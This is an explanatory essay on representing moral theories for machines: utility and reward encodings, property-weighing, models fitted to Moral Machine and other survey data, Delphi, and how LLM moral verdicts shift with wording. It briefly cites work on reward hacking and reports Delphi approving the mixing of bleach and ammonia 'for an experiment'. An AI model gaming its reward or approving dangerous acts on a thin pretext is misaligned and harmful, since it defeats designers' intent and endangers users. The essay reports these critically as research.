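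The dominance condition rules out theories that permit any option that is good enough. Brown's example is a rule that permits any option with at least 0.8 times the well-being of every alternative. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the rule permits 100 and 120 but not 80. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the rule permits both 100 and 80. No fixed ranking can produce both results, because the first requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to rank equally.

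In the key-and-cyclist case too, once an ambulance is coming, a maximiser lets the woman choose between waiting and going on only if the two options score the same. Waiting scores 1 and going on scores 2, so she has to go on. The numerical encoding is therefore as strict as the logical one was at first.

### When one value always comes first

Dreier's remedy also covers absolute rules. If a theory forbids breaking promises whatever the consequences, the consequentialist version gives promise-breaking a "lexically prior negative weight", which no amount of anything else can outweigh. This satisfies Brown's definition, which requires only a ranking, but some rankings do not correspond to any quantity.

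Suppose a theory ranks outcomes by the cyclist's safety and considers punctuality only to break ties. Safety, *s*, can take any value between 0 and 1. For each value of *s*, being on time is better than being late, so a utility function *u* must make *u*(*s*, on time) higher than *u*(*s*, late), which leaves a gap between them. The gaps for different values of *s* cannot overlap, because a safer late arrival must score higher than a less safe punctual one. Every gap contains a fraction, so each value of *s* would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no utility function can represent this ranking. The same argument applies if punctuality is continuous too.

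The problem goes away when the set of options is finite, because a programmer can number them from worst to best. Four outcomes could score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Computers store only finitely many values, so the proof might seem irrelevant to them.

However, the difficulty returns when outcomes are uncertain, even with only three of them: the cyclist is safe and the woman is on time (A), the cyclist is safe and she is late (B), or the cyclist is harmed and she is on time (C). Continuity requires some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. Under strict priority there is no such gamble, because any chance of C makes it worse than B, and without that chance it is just A, which is better than B. So no numbers for the three outcomes will give expected utilities that match the theory's ranking. If the harm were scored as a million times worse than the lateness, she would still go on when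 her chance of averting it was one in ten million. Strict priority would require her to stop, and to do the same for every stranger who might conceivably need her. This demand is a reason to doubt the theory, but a faithful encoding should still reproduce it.

A machine can't apply strict priority by maximising a single number, but it can use a list of numbers and compare the later ones only when the earlier ones tie. Bowling and colleagues mention that Melvin Hausner extended utility theory to several dimensions in 1953 by dropping continuity.

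### Can rewards express a promise?

So far the woman has made one choice. For a series of choices, computer scientists often use a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a starting state, a reward for each step and a discount factor γ, which can make later rewards count for less. A policy picks an action for every state, and its value is the expected sum

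*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

"Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising an expected sum of this kind captures everything we mean by goals and purposes.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied a version of this question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A designer chooses a set of acceptable policies and looks for a reward that gives them a higher value than all the others. For some sets, no such reward exists. One example is the rule that an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why. If two policies are both optimal, so is any policy that follows one in some states and the other elsewhere. A reward that permits always going north and always going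 east therefore also permits zigzagging.

Rewards can fail to capture the duty to keep a promise for a similar reason. Suppose the woman may either tell her friend that she is coming and then come, or say that she isn't and stay at home. Coming after she has said no is unacceptable, because her friend will have gone elsewhere, and so is staying at home after she has said yes. At half past five she has to choose, but the state records only the time and where she is. The reward for coming must be higher than the reward for staying if she said yes, and lower if she said no. That is impossible, because the state is the same in both cases and so the two rewards are too.

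The solution is to put the past into the state. "Half past five, having said yes" and "half past five, having said no" become two states, and each can have its own rewards. Bowling and colleagues show that if preferences over whole histories satisfy the four earlier conditions, a reward that depends on the history always exists. The reward for an event is the utility of the history with the event minus the utility of the history without it. But the agent may need to remember the whole history to compute it. There are more than a million possible histories of 20 yes-or-no events, so in practice a designer has to choose which parts of the past to keep. Promises obviously belong in the state, and perhaps debts, apologies and old favours do too.

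Bowling and colleagues also show that a reward on present experience alone is enough exactly when a fifth axiom holds. Under this axiom, an earlier event may shrink or erase the difference between two continuations but may not reverse their order. A promise can reverse the order, making coming better than staying when it would otherwise have been worse.

Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and nearly always found some that no reward could express. Real moral requirements are not random sets, so we can infer little from these experiments about how often such failures would occur in ethics. Abel and colleagues also showed that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for general-purpose moral reasoning,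 because a designer who doesn't know where the machine will operate may be unable to write a suitable reward.

Using several rewards at once helps. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) shows that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. Bowling and colleagues point out that this requires giving up at least one of their axioms.

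More recent work focuses on whether rewards are a good way to write goals down, rather than whether they can express every goal. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) leaves the reward hypothesis open and studies ways of combining rewards other than adding them up, such as judging a plan by its worst moment. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes replacing the reward function with explicit goals and constraints, partly because maximising reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that a notation can be judged on more than what it can express, and that rewards have historically mattered more for the computations they make possible than for what they can express.

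Augmented utilitarianism instead widens what the utility function covers. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) observe that classical utilitarianism assigns utilities to snapshots of the world, which show only what an act did to the people it affected. Augmented utilitarianism's functions cover a period of time and can also include the agent, the action and the perceiver (the person judging the case). A designer could therefore include the woman's promise, her reasons for stopping, and whether the judge is her friend or the cyclist. Despite its name, the framework is not a moral theory. It leaves society to choose the values, and designers are supposed to update them as people change their minds.

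### Which properties matter, and how

A different approach starts from the reasons for a verdict. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, introduce it with an example from Amartya Sen. A polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. If there are big, medium and small slices, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big slice has gone, the medium one is the biggest, so the guest must take the small one. A single ranking of the slices would have to place the medium one both level with the small one and below it.

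One could keep the ranking by treating "the medium slice when a bigger one is available" as a separate option. But if the description of an option always includes its whole context, no option ever occurs twice, and any set of verdicts fits some ranking, which only lists the verdicts without explaining them.

Dietrich and List represent a moral theory in two parts. For each context *K*, the theory specifies a set of properties that matter. A weighing relation, ⊵, then states which bundles of properties outweigh or tie with which others. If N(*x*, *K*) is the bundle of relevant properties that option *x* has in context *K*, then *x* is permissible when

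N(*x*, *K*) ⊵ N(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*.

Both cases can be encoded without numbers. In the cake case, the only relevant property is being the biggest slice on offer, and an option without it outweighs an option with it. The key-and-cyclist case needs three properties: keeping a promise, comforting a hurt person, and giving help that nobody else is giving. If nobody else is there, stopping has the last two, which together outweigh keeping the promise, so she must stop. If help has arrived, stopping only comforts the cyclist. If comforting and promise-keeping tie, she may do either, which is what many people would say.

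This format can also handle the theories that resist consequentialising. The context can include who is choosing, so different people can have different aims. For a theory with absolute prohibitions, the weighing relation can allow an option to outweigh another only if it violates no prohibition. No option is then permissible in a dilemma, where every option violates one. The "good enough" rule needs only one property, which an option has if its well-being is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative.

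The representation also distinguishes between theories that give the same verdict in every case. Someone who cares only about the friend's disappointment and someone who cares about the promise itself may both tell the woman to go on, but their lists of relevant properties differ, which is important in a test of moral competence.

Dietrich and List point out, however, that their format can represent any set of verdicts if every logically possible property is allowed. A theorist could explain why stopping is permissible by citing the property "being the option of stopping in this context". Dietrich and List suggest excluding such properties. If a format can represent any set of verdicts, the fact that a moral view fits it is no evidence that morality has a simple structure, and the quality of the explanation depends on which properties are chosen.

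### Filling in the values

Representing a moral theory is often easy. Utilitarianism takes one line in Dietrich and List's notation: only total welfare matters, and more outweighs less. To apply it on the road, the woman would have to work out the consequences of each act and also know how much welfare they would produce. A theory that gives weight to both promises and injuries also fits the notation easily, but someone still has to decide how serious an injury must be to outweigh a promise.

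People who design AI systems face the same problem with rewards. In the model used by *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the designer's true preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent maximises an approximation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a handwritten reward, which often doesn't match what the person who wrote it wanted, and repairs it by asking people which of two courses of behaviour they prefer. This can improve the reward without anyone stating the true one.

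Replacing numbers with properties still leaves many comparisons to make. Ten yes-or-no properties form 1,024 bundles, and a complete weighing relation has to cover more than half a million pairs of bundles. Simple rules, such as "fewer violations are better", settle many pairs at once, but someone has to defend those rules too.

Someone also has to choose the list of properties. Aliman and Kester call part of this difficulty the moral chunking problem, and compare it to an infant's task of dividing a stream of sound into words. People habitually pick out morally relevant events from their experience, but an AI system does not do so automatically.

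## What can a machine learn from cases reduced to lists of features?

Once someone has chosen the list of features, a machine can work out from people's choices how much weight to give each feature. Researchers show people pairs of options, record which one each person picks, and have a program search for the weights that best reproduce those choices. The options must all have the same form, so each becomes a row in a table with one column per feature.

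### From choices to weights

A yes-or-no feature gets a 1 or a 0, and a feature such as the number of people hurt gets a count. Computer scientists call the row a feature vector. The logistic choice model then gives the probability that a person chooses option A over option B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*·(*x*A − *x*B)))

Here *x*A and *x*B are the two rows, and *w* holds one weight for each column. The program subtracts B's row from A's, multiplies each difference by its weight and adds the results. A total of 0 gives a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the total grows.

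The program fits the weights by adjusting them until the model gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. In the simplest case, two options differ in only one feature, and 75 out of 100 people choose the option that has it. The best weight for that feature is then the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.1.

The key-and-cyclist case can use the same three properties as before. Suppose a survey of similar cases produced the weights in the bottom row, and somebody has already called an ambulance:

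| | Keeps a promise | Comforts a hurt person | Gives help nobody else is giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The total for stopping is −1.2 + 0.9 = −0.3, so the model predicts that 43 per cent of people would stop. If nobody has called, the last entry for stopping changes to 1, which raises the total to 1.7 and the prediction to 85 per cent. These predictions address only the value problem, which is how a population's judgements would split.

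The table has no column for the rain, the friend's insulin or the severity of the injury, and none for whether the woman is a nurse or knocked the cyclist over herself. Two cases that differ only in such facts have identical rows, so the model gives them the same probability whatever the weights are. Collecting more choices with the same columns doesn't separate them. A missing fact can also distort the weights the model learns. If most of the promises in the survey were trivial, 1.2 is the weight of a trivial promise, and the program will apply it to the promise about the insulin as well.

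### Forty million choices about crashing cars

The best-known experiment with cases of this kind is now history, but later work still uses its data. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident, and clicked on whichever of two outcomes they preferred. The dilemmas varied nine things:

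- people or pets;
- more lives or fewer;
- young or old;
- men or women;
- fit or less fit;
- higher or lower social status;
- crossing legally or illegally;
- passengers or pedestrians;
- staying on course or swerving.

Vice reported that the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Because the website generated the dilemmas partly at random, the researchers could compare how often people spared characters with and without a given attribute. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than for old ones. The preference for staying on course, which philosophers discuss at length in trolley cases, was among the weakest.

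MIT News reported at least 100 responses from each of 130 countries. The researchers grouped countries by their pattern of answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one contained much of Latin America, along with France and some countries under French influence. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. These differences correlated with institutions and culture. For example, people from countries with a stronger rule of law were less forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. These correlations don't show what caused the differences, and each country's result is an average over people who disagreed with one another.

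Critics objected more to the design than to the calculations. The participants were volunteers who had found a website, and many were young, educated men. Collecting forty million answers reduces random error but doesn't make the volunteers representative. The dilemmas also supplied facts that no car or driver would have, such as a pedestrian's occupation and exactly who would die.

Another objection is that the choice of features forced participants to make distinctions they might reject. When a dilemma's two sides differed only in that one was an athlete and the other a large person, a participant who thought fitness irrelevant still had to pick one. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that people who could also choose to treat both sides equally often did. The experiment therefore measured whom people favor when they have to discriminate, and gives little evidence of whether they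 think a car should discriminate at all.

### What a simple model missed

Averages for single attributes can hide how attributes combine. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths looked for such combinations in about 15.2 million of the decisions, all about an empty car that had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

The simplest model was a logistic one with a value for each of the 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. A group's value was the sum of its members' values. A second model used only two rules, which penalised a group if saving it required the car to swerve or if its members were crossing illegally. A hybrid combined the values with the rules and had only 22 parameters.

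They also trained a neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of simple units and adjusts the connections between them. It had more than 3,000 parameters but received the same facts as the hybrid. It predicted worse than the simple models with small samples but better than them with large ones. The hybrid must therefore have been missing something systematic.

The dilemmas where the hybrid was most wrong are a poor guide to what it misses, because with so many dilemmas, the largest errors mostly reflect noise in the data. In one dilemma, over 99 per cent of 649 participants appeared to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In each of 44 very similar dilemmas, at most 25.5 per cent killed the humans.

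Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the hybrid's predictions with the network's instead of with the raw answers. Let *f* be the true proportion of people who would choose one side and *g* the hybrid's prediction. If the recorded proportion is *f* plus random noise with variance σ², the expected squared gap between the recorded proportion and *g* is (*f* − *g*)² + σ². Replacing the recorded proportion with the network's prediction removes the σ² but adds the network's errors. This is better once there is enough data to make those errors small.

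The largest gaps came from dilemmas in which the car could stay on course and hit a human crossing illegally, or swerve and hit an animal crossing legally. The hybrid added the penalty for illegal crossing to the penalty for swerving, and together they outweighed the difference in value between human and animal. In one dilemma it predicted that 70 per cent of people would let the human die, while the network predicted 27 per cent and the true figure was 30 per cent. People seemed to put humans before animals regardless of the other penalties, so the researchers added that as a rule. They repeated the procedure, adding other contrasts and then combinations of two and three features, until the simple model matched the network.

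| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid after four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always giving the majority's recorded answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The bottom row is the upper limit for a model that gives one answer per dilemma. People who see the same dilemma disagree, so such a model cannot predict all their answers.

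New experiments, with predictions registered in advance, confirmed three further patterns with small exceptions. When the choice was between a person and a dog, participants saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved other people. They were also more forgiving of children who crossed illegally alone than of those who did so with an adult. A purely additive model can't produce that result, because adding the same adult to both groups leaves *x*A − *x*B, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. Finally, where there was no crossing signal, participants gave women and athletes some benefit of the doubt, but treated men and large people almost as if they were crossing illegally.

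These results are good evidence that a readable model can predict as well as an opaque one if someone finds the right combinations. Because the improved model was meant to predict what people choose, it needed an exception that gave criminals less protection than other humans, and this exception made it more accurate.

### When may someone cut in line?

Most moral judgements concern smaller things than runaway cars, which are rare. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people about waiting in line. They wrote 25 short scenarios set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, each with a different reason for going to the front. For example, one customer went to the front because he had dropped his soup spoon, and another because he wanted a sandwich. After excluding inattentive participants, the study included answers from 301 people.

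Each participant answered yes or no to whether cutting in was acceptable. They also rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, how much better or worse off it would make the person cutting in, the first, middle and last people in line, and the line as a whole. Finally, they said what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in and how likely the situation was.

No simple rule fitted all the answers. "You may cut in unless you want what the line is for" fits the spoon and sandwich cases, but most participants let someone about to vomit cut in to use the toilet, and most refused a customer with questions about next week's catering order. Participants were split almost evenly on someone who only wanted to wash their hands. The rating about everybody doing the same was the most closely related to the verdict, while the benefit to the person cutting in had no clear effect.

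The researchers represented this by extending an existing notation for conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine to white if there is meat. Their version, called a SEP-net, has three layers. Scenario variables record the location and the reason, evaluation variables hold the ratings, and a preference variable holds the verdict. Some verdicts depend directly on the location, which represents following a rule without much thought. Others depend on the ratings, which represents working out the effects.

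The simpler of two versions divides the ratings on each question into four bands. For each location, reason and band, it looks up the verdict that most people in the training data gave. It then takes a majority vote across the questions and breaks ties by location.

In a later summary with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) overstate the results when they describe the model as outperforming standard machine learning. Its main advantage is that a person can read it. It predicted 78.7 per cent of verdicts, exactly as many as XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, and was ahead by a fraction of a point on a measure that combines two kinds of error. It trained faster and beat the other methods in the comparison, but the researchers ran all of those with default settings.

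The model also relied heavily on human evaluation, because it predicted each person's verdict from that person's own ratings of how the people in line would suffer. It keeps a separate record for every reason, so it could be tested only on new answers to the same 25 scenarios.

### Principles learned from scored duties

In the 2010s, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed GenEth, a program that learns from ethicists rather than crowds. An ethicist scores two actions by how far each satisfies or violates certain duties, and says which is preferable. The program uses the differences between the scores to search for a principle consistent with every verdict so far.

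Suppose nobody has called an ambulance, and stopping scores 4 points higher than going on for the duty to help but 2 points lower for the duty to keep promises. The ethicist prefers stopping. Once an ambulance is on its way, stopping scores only 1 point higher on helping, and she prefers going on. One principle that fits both cases is that an action is preferable if it scores at least 4 points higher on helping and no more than 2 points lower on promises. A full principle may contain several such clauses, and an action needs to meet only one of them to be preferable. The clauses are thresholds that a person can read and dispute, unlike logistic weights.

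GenEth can also detect that its list is too short. If the friend needs her insulin and the ethicist now prefers going on, even though the scores are the same as in the first case, no principle can fit both verdicts. The ethicist then has to use a finer scale or add a duty, such as preventing harm to the friend. This improves on a fixed table, but GenEth detects the problem only after a person has judged the new case correctly, and the person also has to supply the missing duty.

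In the Andersons' own test, five ethicists answered 28 questions and agreed with the program about 88 per cent of the time. The questions came from a few fields for which the program had already learned principles, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would judge cases in general.

### Who should get the kidney?

Kidney allocation should suit feature lists better than most moral problems, because patients already have medical records. In 2018, Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked people to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. They fitted a score to each of the eight possible profiles, using a model closely related to the logistic model, and used the scores only to choose between allocations that gave the same number of transplants.

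In their review of computational ethics, Awad and colleagues suggest that a program could also learn from past decisions. It could study how hospitals ration intensive care and identify factors that are missing from the official criteria. Some of these factors might be sound and others prejudiced, so ethicists and clinicians, with advice from the public, would have to decide which to keep. The program could find only recorded factors, or others that correlated with them.

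Interviews suggest what such models leave out. Vijay Keswani and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain their choices between kidney patients. Participants valued the same attributes differently and simplified hard comparisons in different ways. Some changed their minds, and some were unsure because they wanted more information. A logistic model can imitate the choices of a person who looks at age first and ignores everything else unless the ages are close, but its weights don't accurately describe how that person decides. Twenty interviews can't show how common each habit is, and people's accounts of their own reasoning may be wrong. Still, asking for more information is a natural part of moral judgement, and a model that must choose between two complete rows of data can't do it.

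Some of the same researchers later asked more than 400 people repeated questions over several sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Some of this is carelessness and some may be reconsideration, but a fitted model treats both as noise.

### Cases outside the table

How much we can conclude from good predictions depends on what was new in the test. The line study tested its model on new answers to familiar scenarios. Agrawal and colleagues used a harder test, holding back whole dilemmas so that the model had to predict answers about groups of pedestrians that weren't in its training data. Good predictions there are evidence of generalisation, but only to new combinations of the same 20 characters, two positions and three crossing signals.

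Neither test could reveal a missing feature. The Moral Machine's designers built every dilemma out of the listed features, so there were no other facts for a model to miss. The 80.4 per cent ceiling applies only to dilemmas of that kind. On a real road, the list of facts that could matter is open-ended. If an unlisted fact decides one case in a hundred, a model can get all of those cases wrong and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. A language model can now fill in the listed features from a written story and suggest new ones, though it may suggest the wrong ones.

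Awad, Levine and colleagues write that if you are helping someone who has just fallen off a bike outside, you can probably buy a bottle of water without waiting in line. Few readers would need to think about this for long. But the fallen cyclist is not among the 25 reasons in the researchers' data, so the model has no record from which to predict people's judgment.

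## Is ordinary language a good enough format?

Text is the most general format anyone has tried, because English already has words for almost everything people argue about. Nobody has to choose predicates, assign utilities or draw up columns first. A table with no column for fallen cyclists can't represent the case of the bottle of water, but anyone can type that case into a language model. The same is true of the friend's insulin and of who knocked the cyclist over.

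A description still contains only what the writer noticed and thought worth mentioning. English also has no fixed rules for deriving a verdict from a description, so it is not a formalism in the way a logic or a utility function is. The language model has to supply the procedure, which it does through numerical computation.

### From words to numbers to a verdict

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Cyclist" might become "cycl" and "ist". It then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long. At this stage "hurt" has the same vector in "the cyclist is hurt" as in "it wouldn't hurt to ask".

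The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which adjust each one to its context. The main operation, called attention, adds information from other tokens to the vector *x*ᵢ of token *i*. In simplified form:

new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ · V*x*ⱼ

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is how relevant token *j* is to token *i*, which the model computes anew for each text, and V is a grid of learned numbers. Each layer performs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel and then transforms each vector separately. By the last layer, the vectors can reflect that it is the cyclist who is hurt and that an ambulance is on its way.

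From the final vector, the model calculates a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

P(*k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σₘ exp(*z*ₘ)

If the only possible answers were "permissible" and "wrong", this would be the logistic choice model again, since only the difference between the two scores would matter. But that difference comes from billions of weights here, instead of the three in the survey model, which anyone can read.

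Developers set those weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next token in a very large collection of text and adjusting the weights to make the actual next token more probable. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. This further training affects whether the model responds to a moral question with a verdict, a list of considerations or a refusal.

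The developers specify the design of the network, the training text and the instructions for the people who rate answers, but they don't write a rule that an ambulance call weakens the case for stopping. If a model's verdict changes when the call is removed from the description, that is probably because the model learned from text by people who thought such details mattered.

It is also unclear whether any part of a model deals specifically with morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in 14 models on attention heads identified as having a role in moral judgement. Removing these heads reduced the gap between a model's scores for the better and worse versions of a moral sentence by 30 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it by only 3 to 4 per cent. But removing the same heads also reduced the gap by 35 per cent for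 other normative judgements and by 30 per cent for descriptive ones. The heads therefore seem to help with judging in general.

### Delphi

The most ambitious attempt to train a language model specifically for moral verdicts predates ChatGPT. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a system that took a short description of almost anything and returned a judgement such as "it's rude".

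They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgements which they assembled from five existing datasets. Most came from Social Chemistry, whose creators took situations from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the Dear Abby advice column. Crowd workers then wrote rules of thumb about them, for example that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. The other datasets covered clear-cut ethical scenarios, short moral stories, offensive social media posts and comparisons between pairs of actions.

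The figure of 1.7 million overstates how many separate judgements people made. Jiang and colleagues entered many of these judgements several times, as statements, as questions and with the grammar altered, so that Delphi could handle different phrasings. They also reversed rules of thumb automatically, turning "it's kind" into "it's rude", to produce statements that Delphi should reject. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules of thumb but supplied more than 970,000 examples for the main task alone.

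Delphi began as T5, a general language model with 11 billion adjustable weights. Some of the same researchers had already trained this model further on questions about everyday common sense, and training it on the Norm Bank took about three more days. Jiang and colleagues compared the result with GPT-3, then among the strongest language models, on examples that Delphi had not seen:

| System | Judgements counted as correct |
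|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, shown 30 examples | 82.8% |
| GPT-3, shown 3 examples | 75.2% |
| GPT-3, shown none | 60.2% |

For the first three figures, crowd workers decided by majority vote whether each answer was plausible. The last figure comes from an automatic comparison of labels, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Delphi was 80.4 per cent accurate at sorting actions into good, bad and up to the individual, while always choosing the most common label would have been 40.6 per cent accurate. The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, which gave Delphi an advantage over GPT-3.

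A better test of generalisation used 259 situations that the researchers had altered by hand. Delphi judged 88.7 per cent of them correctly, against 75.4 per cent for the better version of GPT-3. Its answers often changed in sensible ways. For example, it rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Training on such qualifications seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. A smaller model trained on a random 1 per cent of the Norm Bank did better than one trained on the 7 per cent that had no qualifying phrases.

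One of the examples that Jiang and colleagues chose to show Delphi's strengths is worrying. Delphi labeled mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas, "dangerous", but changed the label to "okay" when the words "for an experiment" were added. The phrase sounds like a justification, and Delphi may have learned that such phrases usually make an action acceptable.

The public found more errors through Delphi's website, where people entered more than four million queries. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the answers showed pervasive biases and inconsistencies. By the time the first critiques appeared, the site carried a warning not to use its outputs as advice.

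### The critics and the reply

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to both the data and the purpose of the project. Some of the judgements in the data were not moral. For example, Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound medical advice but doesn't mean the drinker has done wrong. English uses the same words for practical advice and moral judgement. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what will help me reach my goals, or what the rules require, and only the last could be a moral question.

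Short descriptions also lack context. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved the same dilemmas differently when acting in virtual reality than when reading about them. If people judge written dilemmas differently from ones they face on the spot, a machine trained on text learns only how they judge the written ones.

Their most fundamental objection is to averaging moral judgements. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that when visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was almost exactly right. This works because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because a majority may be prejudiced, as in parts of Europe where most people hold anti-Roma views. They argue that Delphi could at best reproduce the judgements of the population that supplied its data.

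That is a fair description of the value problem, and solving it would be an achievement. But Delphi answers a question with a judgement such as "it's wrong", and doesn't mention that it is predicting the opinions of American crowd workers. Talat and colleagues conclude that, whatever its designers intended, a system that makes moral judgements is bound to be normative, meaning that it tells people what they ought to do.

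Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which added the philosopher Regina Rini as an author. They wrote that they aimed strictly to describe people's moral common sense, and that drawing conclusions about how anyone ought to act would take further arguments. They compared their method to Rawls's 1951 decision procedure. Like the later Rawls, they accepted that patterns in ordinary judgements need correcting with general principles of justice.

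The reply works as a defence of the research, but less well for the website, where the public saw the verdicts without the qualifications. The Norm Bank was not purely descriptive either, since Jiang and colleagues made a reasonable but moral choice to include the dataset of offensive posts, partly to reduce racism and sexism in Delphi's answers. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States.

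### The same walk in two wordings

Suppose the woman with the key decides to go on. One encoding of the case in English is:

> A woman had promised to bring a friend a key by six. On the way she passed a cyclist who had fallen and hurt a leg. Another passer-by had already called an ambulance. The woman walked on and delivered the key on time.

Another is:

> A woman abandoned an injured cyclist in the road so she could drop off a key. She left a stranger to deal with the ambulance and hurried away.

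Both descriptions could fit the same walk. But "abandon" implies that the woman should have stayed, and "left a stranger to deal with" suggests that dealing with the ambulance was her job. Anyone who accepts the second description has already mostly accepted a verdict against her. That description also leaves out the promise, which makes the key sound like an errand. A friendlier writer could have said that she "kept her word" to someone "stranded" in the rain.

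These passages are an illustration, not a test result, but they show why such tests are hard to interpret. A reader who trusts the second writer might reasonably suspect that the woman did something worse than the plain facts suggest, perhaps ignoring the cyclist's pleas to stay. A changed verdict is clearly a mistake only if the new wording gives no new information about what happened.

### How much does wording change the verdict?

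*Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022) was an early attempt to find such mistakes. In it, researchers at the AI company Imbue found a way of prompting GPT-3 that made it more accurate than human labellers on part of ETHICS, a dataset of scenarios with agreed answers. They then easily reversed its answers by rewording some of the scenarios. According to Imbue's summary of the work, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, the changes were minor and didn't really alter the meaning. Larger models were often more confident in the wrong answer. The human labellers' errors were often due to misreading a scenario or clicking the wrong button.

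In an update to that summary, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues report that GPT-4 got most of the reworded scenarios right, so GPT-3's specific weakness had largely gone. They could not tell whether this was because GPT-4 reasoned better or because its developers had trained it differently.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested the problem on a much larger scale. They took 2,939 real conflicts that people had posted on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in early 2025, and had a language model rewrite each one in several ways. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

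Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, because the models gave a different verdict in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when given the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent of the verdicts. These versions either kept the first person but removed the forum's language, or referred to the narrator as "the main person". Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten texts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

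A single added sentence could also push the verdict in a particular direction. The models assigned more blame to narrators who mentioned that most people thought they had overreacted, or who admitted behaving this way before. Narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong often received more blame too. Some of these additions are evidence, since other people's opinions and a history of similar behaviour can bear on who is at fault.

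The verdicts depended even more on how van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for them than on how the story was worded. When the instructions all required a fixed label but differed in other ways, such as whether the explanation or the verdict came first, the verdicts matched only 67.6 per cent of the time. The order of an answer, unlike a story's point of view, gives the model no evidence about who was at fault. This sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, so it probably had more hard cases than the forum does. Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, where people might waver too.

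*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compares models with people directly. The researchers gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. They then made the benefits of breaking it explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family. Most of the resulting shifts made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. A small survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size, 8 to 12 points, but people responded most to family ties, while most of the models responded most to explicit benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did.

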